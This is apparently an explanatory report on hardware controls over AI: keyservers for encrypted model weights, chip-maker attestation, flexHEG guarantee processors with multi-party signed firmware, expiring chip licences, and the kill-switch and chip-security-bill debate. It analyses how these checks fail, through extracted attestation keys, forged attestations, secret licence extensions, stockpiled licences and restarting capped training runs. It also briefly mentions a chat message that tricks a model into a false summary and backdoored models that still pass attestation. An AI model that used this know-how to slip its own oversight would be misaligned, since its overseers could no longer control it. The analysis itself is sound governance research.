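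#### The keyserver as a chokepoint

Anthropic acknowledges that the decision about which machines to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver". Whoever writes the keyserver's policy can block a model by withholding its decryption key, or approve a loader that leaks the weights or changes the answers. The keyserver doesn't need a signing key to do this, because a machine without the decryption key has only unreadable data.

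The keyserver can also let a developer keep control over a model after delivering it, which developers normally can't do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest encrypting a model's weights so that it can be installed on a customer's premises without letting the customer read them. If the developer runs the keyserver, the customer needs the developer's permission each time a machine starts. If Anthropic had delivered Claude Gov this way and run the keyserver, the government's fear of a shutdown during a military operation would have had a technical basis. A customer could avoid this by insisting on running the keyserver itself, but the developer would then lose control over who uses the weights.

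If the keyserver refuses a key to a machine that already has it, the model keeps running until the machine restarts, unless the loader is built to delete the key and request it again every few hours. Frequent renewal lets the keyserver withdraw permission quickly, but a short outage could then stop every copy. Designers of licences for AI chips face the same trade-off.

Several parties can share control by splitting the decryption key with Shamir's method. Suppose the developer, the cloud company and an outside auditor each run a keyserver with one share, and any two shares are enough to reconstruct the key. Each keyserver checks the machine's attestation and encrypts its share to the loader, which combines the shares inside the TEE. The loader needs the whole key to decrypt the weights, but the parties can inspect the loader first to make sure it won't export the key.

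Under this two-of-three rule, it takes two parties to approve an altered loader or to block a new machine. Anthropic says it is exploring independent keyservers run by other parties. The split also affects reliability. If each keyserver is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, and they fail independently, a system that needs all three will be unavailable about 0.3 percent of the time, or 26 hours a year. A system that needs any two will be unavailable for less than two minutes a year.

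Attestation can also stop a company from quietly disabling an approval rule on its own servers. If the program that counts the signatures is part of the measured software, editing it changes the measurement, and the keyservers will not release the key.

None of this binds a developer who keeps an unencrypted copy of the weights, because the developer could encrypt that copy under a new key and set up a new keyserver with no outside parties. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat the protection. They suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to keep the weights encrypted from the start of training, so that even its own staff cannot read them directly. A developer would need the other parties' consent only if it did this.

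Anthropic also suggests that a future loader might refuse to run the model without a signature from a safety classifier, a program that judges whether a request is harmful. This would extend the chokepoint from machines to individual requests. Whoever controlled the classifier's signing key could block any user's request, and someone who stole the key could approve every request.

### Chip makers as the roots of attestation

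Every attestation depends on a key inside a chip, and the chip's maker decides which keys are genuine. AMD puts a secret in each processor during production. The processor derives its signing key from that secret and the versions of its internal software, so an update gives it a new key. An AMD service issues the matching certificate, signed by an intermediate authority under AMD's root.

Someone who controlled AMD's certifying keys could create a certificate for a processor that does not exist. They could then sign any measurement as that processor, and phones or keyservers that rely only on AMD would accept it. InfoQ (2025) reports that a commenter on Google's system was concerned that a TEE's maker holds the keys and could share access if willing or compelled. No maker is known to have done so, but AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so one government could order all three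 to share access.

The makers can also block machines. AMD can do this only crudely, because its revocation list covers only the intermediate authorities. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, AMD has no way to revoke the certificate of a single chip, and each certificate lasts seven years. If a thief extracted one processor's key, AMD would have to either reject every processor certified under the same authority or leave the stolen key valid. The company that checks the attestation therefore has to keep its own list of chips to accept or refuse.

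NVIDIA plays a more active part because WhatsApp's servers check the attestation of their NVIDIA GPUs with software that ultimately consults NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA has not published how the process works. It could refuse to approve a GPU, and an outage of its service could disrupt new connections, although a server can store earlier answers for a while.

Some services use a chip maker as the verifier for the whole machine. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that Model Vault Encrypted uses Intel Trust Authority, and NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment* describes Intel Trust Authority as an independent verifier for a Google cloud product. Intel Trust Authority is independent of the cloud company that runs the machines, but when the machine has an Intel processor, Intel both certifies the processor and checks the evidence it produces. A second verifier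 would then add little unless it also relied on hardware from another maker.

#### Keys extracted in 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations that pass the normal checks. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist this kind of physical attack.

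The makers' position is consistent with their documentation, but it leaves a gap for AI services. Attestation is supposed to let users avoid trusting the company that operates the data centre, yet that company has physical access to the machines. In the summer of 2025, NCC Group judged hardware attacks on WhatsApp's service improbable, provided that the app accepted only machines known to belong to Meta. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines in external logs. This stops an outsider from using a key extracted from another processor, but it does not stop Meta's staff from attacking a machine on the list.

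Apple's requirement of two independent roots would help more, because an attacker would need keys from two makers' hardware. Guards, cameras and sealed equipment also make an attack harder, but users have to rely on the operator or an auditor who has visited to confirm those measures.

### The approved list and its owner

A matching measurement shows that a server loaded the expected files but, like a valid signature, does not show that the files are good. A model with a back door will pass if its hash is on the approved list. In WhatsApp's case, a person in a group chat could write a message that tricks the model into giving a false summary, even while the server runs the approved weights and prompts.

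In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, attestation could have shown officials that the deployed model was the one they had tested, but not that Anthropic had trained it honestly.

Somebody also has to decide which releases belong on the list. A draft in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* notes that a verifier needs an outside provider to supply trusted reference values, which are the measurements it should expect. That provider has much the same power as the holder of a signing key, because it can leave a release off the list or add an altered one. Apple and Google own their lists. Meta needs Cloudflare's signature, but the public cannot read the weights and prompts whose hashes Cloudflare signs, and Cloudflare has no evident duty to test them.

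A stronger arrangement would also require a signature from an independent auditor who has examined the release. Before signing, the auditor could build the serving code from source, compare the prompts with a published policy and test the model. A bad release would then reach users unnoticed only if both the developer and the auditor were dishonest or mistaken. The auditor could delay urgent fixes, though, and might still miss a back door.

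Even a perfect list does not keep a service running. Cohere's *Security Model* states that the infrastructure operator can still stop or restart the protected environment. Attestation only lets users refuse a server and cannot make a company provide one, so it could not have kept two of Anthropic's models available when they went offline in June 2026.

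## AI chips that need signed licences and firmware

An attestation shows what a server is running but does not stop its owner from running something else. Some researchers want AI chips to enforce rules directly, by working only if they have a recent signature from an outside party. This would deliberately create a chokepoint that a government or group of governments could use to limit dangerous AI development.

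### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes one such design, called flexHEG. A small secure computer called the guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its work against a set of rules. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering. A simple enclosure would only show inspectors that someone had opened it, while a stronger one would respond to tampering by permanently disabling the chip, which matters if the owner no longer cares about getting caught.

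In the preferred design, the guarantee processor sits in the network card, and all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the processor can stop the training by blocking that data.

One possible rule would limit a training run to 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each guarantee processor would count its own chip's operations and attach a log to outgoing data, listing the counts of every chip that had contributed. The chips would halt at the limit, but an owner might then save the unfinished model and load it into a "new" run. To slow this workaround, the chips could reject outside data unless an auditor had recorded its hash at least three months earlier. Reaching 10^27 operations in stages would then take more than two years.

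In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned only one flexHEG prototype, which measured a chip's power use. They proposed a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, and thought deployment could take two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing hardware.

### How the guarantee processor counts signatures

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so changing them requires a signed update. A phone accepts an update with its maker's signature alone, but a guarantee processor would require signatures from k of n approvers, such as governments. Petrie and Aarne give this signature check as a short program, which works as follows.

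1. The program receives the update file, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and the number k.
2. It calculates the SHA-256 hash of the file.
3. It creates an empty set to hold the names of valid signers.
4. It takes the next signature on the list and skips it if the name is not in the table.
5. It also skips the signature if the name is already in the set, so nobody can reach the threshold by signing repeatedly.
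6. It looks up the signer's public key and checks the signature against the hash.
7. If the signature is valid, it adds the name to the set. If the set now has at least k names, the program returns "true" and the update can proceed.
8. Otherwise it goes back to step 4. If it runs out of signatures first, it returns "false".

Suppose the table lists signers A to E, k is 3, and an update arrives with six signatures.

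| Signature | Result | Valid signers so far |
|---|---|---|
| A, valid | Counted | 1 |
| A again | Skipped as a duplicate | 1 |
| F, valid | Skipped, because F is not in the table | 1 |
| B, invalid | Not counted | 1 |
| C, valid | Counted | 2 |
| D, valid | Counted, and the program returns "true" | 3 |

The program compares names rather than keys, so if somebody entered the same public key under two names, its holder would count twice. It also doesn't check whether the update is newer than the installed version, so the device needs separate rollback protection.

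An update can change the table of signers and the number of signatures required (k). Under a 3-of-5 rule, three approvers could therefore remove the other two by signing an update. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some kinds of update than for others. Changes to the approval rule should probably require the most, since any group that can make them can also give itself the power to approve every other kind of update.

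### Licences that expire

An operator who dislikes a new rule could refuse to install the update. This does no harm if the chips only provide evidence, because an attestation shows which version each chip is running. But if the rules are meant to bind everyone, the approvers need a way to compel installation.

Petrie and Aarne propose requiring each chip to regularly receive a signed licence stating the lowest firmware version it may run. The guarantee processor stops the AI chip if the licence has expired or the installed version is too old. The chip needs no internet connection, because someone can bring the licence on a storage device.

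Suppose licences last three months, and a chip running firmware version 7 receives one on 1 January. On 2 January the approvers publish version 8, which blocks a dangerous kind of training. The operator can ignore version 8 until the end of March, because the existing licence still permits version 7. The next licence will require version 8, and the chip will stop without a new licence. The same delay applies to an update that fixes a security flaw the operator wants to exploit.

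Shorter licences reduce this delay but mean more work for operators and carry the same outage risk as frequent renewals from a keyserver. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, so a secret facility could receive them without leaking anything. The chip also needs a trustworthy clock. If the clock only counts processor cycles, an owner can leave the chip idle and save the licence for later.

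### Deadlock, secret extensions and double approval

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how governments might share this power. In their basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs must all sign every update, and each update has its own expiry date.

If the approvers can't agree on the next update before the current one expires, every device locks. One state could exploit this by refusing to sign until the others make concessions. The danger is greater if that state has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable only its rivals' chips.

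Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the current version. With a single signature enough, a deadlock could lock the devices only if every approver refused to sign. But one approver could then cheat. Suppose all of them sign a stricter version 8, and one also secretly extends version 7 for its own data centres. The chips there would keep running under the old rules because they couldn't detect that version 8 exists.

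Requiring more signatures makes a secret extension harder but an honest one easier to block. If two of three states must sign, no state can extend the old version alone, but any two can threaten the third with a shutdown by refusing to sign.

Approvers could also authorise two different updates for the same period. Under a 3-of-5 rule, approvers A, B and C could sign one version while C, D and E sign another. Devices would accept either version, even though only C had signed both. If every update needed all five signatures, this deception would require all five approvers to sign both versions.

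| Remedy | Main weakness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Let some approvers extend the current version | They can do so secretly | Simple to program, but states would have to negotiate the number of signatures |
| Make chips attest which version they run | An owner can claim that missing chips were lost in transit | Processors already attest their software, though researchers extracted some attestation keys in 2025 |
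| Keep each approver's key in a device that refuses to sign conflicting versions | A copy of the key outside the device would defeat it | An idea that still needs research |
| Let expired chips fall back to a limited set of permitted uses | Nobody can fix a flaw in the fallback rules without the owners' cooperation | Very hard to build into early versions |

The signing device in the third remedy would number everything it signs and keep a record, so it could reject a request that overlaps with an earlier one. States would still want backup devices, and two devices with the same key could sign conflicting versions unless they shared records. Chips could also refuse any update or extension missing from a public log, which would expose secret extensions.

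The fallback rules would work like a bill of rights for chip owners. For example, they could always allow small computations, or the use of models that authorities had already approved as safe. A deadlock would then stop frontier research without shutting down everything else. States might also be more willing to accept a majority vote on new rules if losing the vote could not disable their chips completely. Major states would probably still want a veto, which requires n − k + 1 votes, not the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give.

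They also consider keeping the deadlock, on the grounds that research with global consequences should continue only while every major power consents. This makes more sense if research chips are separate from the chips that run finished models. Otherwise a diplomatic dispute could shut down hospitals' AI systems along with the research.

### Offline licensing and who can withhold permission

A simpler scheme gives the decision to one regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of offline licensing that manufacturers might be able to add to existing AI chips within a year. The firmware would only count how long a chip has run, without examining what it computes.

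Each licence is a small signed file with the chip's identifier, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence with the right identifier, a licence number higher than any it has used before, and a valid signature from the regulator. It records the licence number, counts down the cycles as it works, and halts at zero unless it finds another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which last almost six days at two billion cycles a second.

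The chip has to keep a record of used licences in memory that its owner can't reset. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, each of which can be blown only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds. A chip with 60 spare fuses that uses one per licence would get one licence a month over a five-year life, so the regulator could take up to a month to stop it. Owners could also stockpile licences. To prevent this, the regulator could demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

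Petrie thinks chip makers should not decide who gets a licence, because fear of bad publicity might keep them from refusing customers. But in his design the manufacturer still signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key, so it could sign a version that accepts a different regulator's licences or skips the licence check. A government with authority over the manufacturer might order it to do so, much as the FBI wanted Apple to disable the limits on guessing passcodes.

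A later design removes this power by putting the licence key in the circuitry. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block performs an essential task, such as routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

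Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on, and sends out a nonce that the licence must be issued for. Smuggled chips stop by default, so the regulator doesn't have to find them or send them a signal. For the same reason, destroying every copy of the licence keys would stop all the chips permanently. A thief with the keys could license any number of chips, and nobody could replace the public key built into them. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together.

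| | Licence check in firmware | Licence check in the circuitry | FlexHEG with k of n approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the chips | The regulator, by withholding licences | Whoever controls the licence keys | Enough approvers to prevent renewal |
| Who can remove the check with a signature | The manufacturer | Nobody, though the key holder can issue very large licences | Any k approvers |
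| If the licence keys are lost | The manufacturer can install a new public key | The chips stop for good | The others can replace a lost key if at least k remain |

A group of states could reduce the regulator's power to block chips by agreeing that a licence from any one of them is enough. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip would then stop only if all of them refused to license it. But any one state could keep smuggled or misused chips running, which would defeat much of the scheme's purpose.

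### The dispute over kill switches

Supporters disagree about how much control they want. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests licences for chips exported to countries where theft or smuggling is likely. A stolen chip would shut down or slow down once its licence ran out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes much further, proposing that a national regulator or treaty body set computing quotas. The regulator or treaty body could halt AI development on chips already in use by refusing to renew their licences.

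A guarantee processor could provide many of the benefits without an off switch. Even if it only produced evidence, rival states could use it to check each other's promises. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one that relies on locks. If one state defected, the others could respond immediately, whereas a state that had secretly defeated its locks could get ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

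Nvidia opposes remote disabling altogether. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the data. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the back door damaged users' trust.

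Reber's criticism is strongest against a secret switch that one party controls. FlexHEG's designers want approval by several parties and an open design that rival states can inspect. They would also restrict it to specialised AI chips, which partly addresses his concern about medical scanners and air-traffic systems that use Nvidia's products. But the owner still couldn't remove the control, and a flaw in the licence check could disable many chips at once. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that if one bloc designed the guarantee processors for another bloc's chips, it could hide a flaw that let it restrict those chips.

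Nvidia already controls a signing key for the H100, which only runs firmware that passes a signature check. If someone stole that key, owners could keep using their chips with the existing firmware. But if the chips also needed licences that expire, they would stop working unless the licensing authority issued new licences.

Reber was also responding to China. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about a supposed back door in the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese data centres under US export rules. Nvidia denied that any back door existed. The episode supports the critics'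 warning about lost sales, because a foreign buyer who suspects a hidden switch may choose another supplier even if the chip has none. Publishing the design would help only if buyers could also confirm that the chips they received matched it.

Supporters reply that controls could increase sales. Petrie argued in 2024 that licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), citing NBC, reports that three security companies made a similar case for location checks in a letter to congressional leaders. The companies develop location-tracking technology and would profit if it were required.

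### Chip-security bills in the United States

In 2025 a US lawmaker proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and allowing them to be blocked from starting, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, concentrates instead on finding smuggled chips.

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department would have to do this within a year of the bill becoming law, according to the version a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic inspections. Rehman objects that operators could prepare for inspections they expect, for example by moving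 evidence before the inspectors arrive.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

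On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and would let Nvidia verify their identity and location during US government inspections. Nvidia also plans physical checks but has not announced penalties for refusing to comply.

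Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's computer and sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia introduced it as an optional service in 2025 and repeated at the time that its chips had no kill switches. Making the software compulsory does not give Nvidia a way to switch a chip off, although Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a customer who removes the software.

On 3 December three chip bills cleared their last obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Chip Security Act would allow either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department could enforce it without requiring any chip to check a signed licence. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match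 Act covers chipmaking equipment. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.
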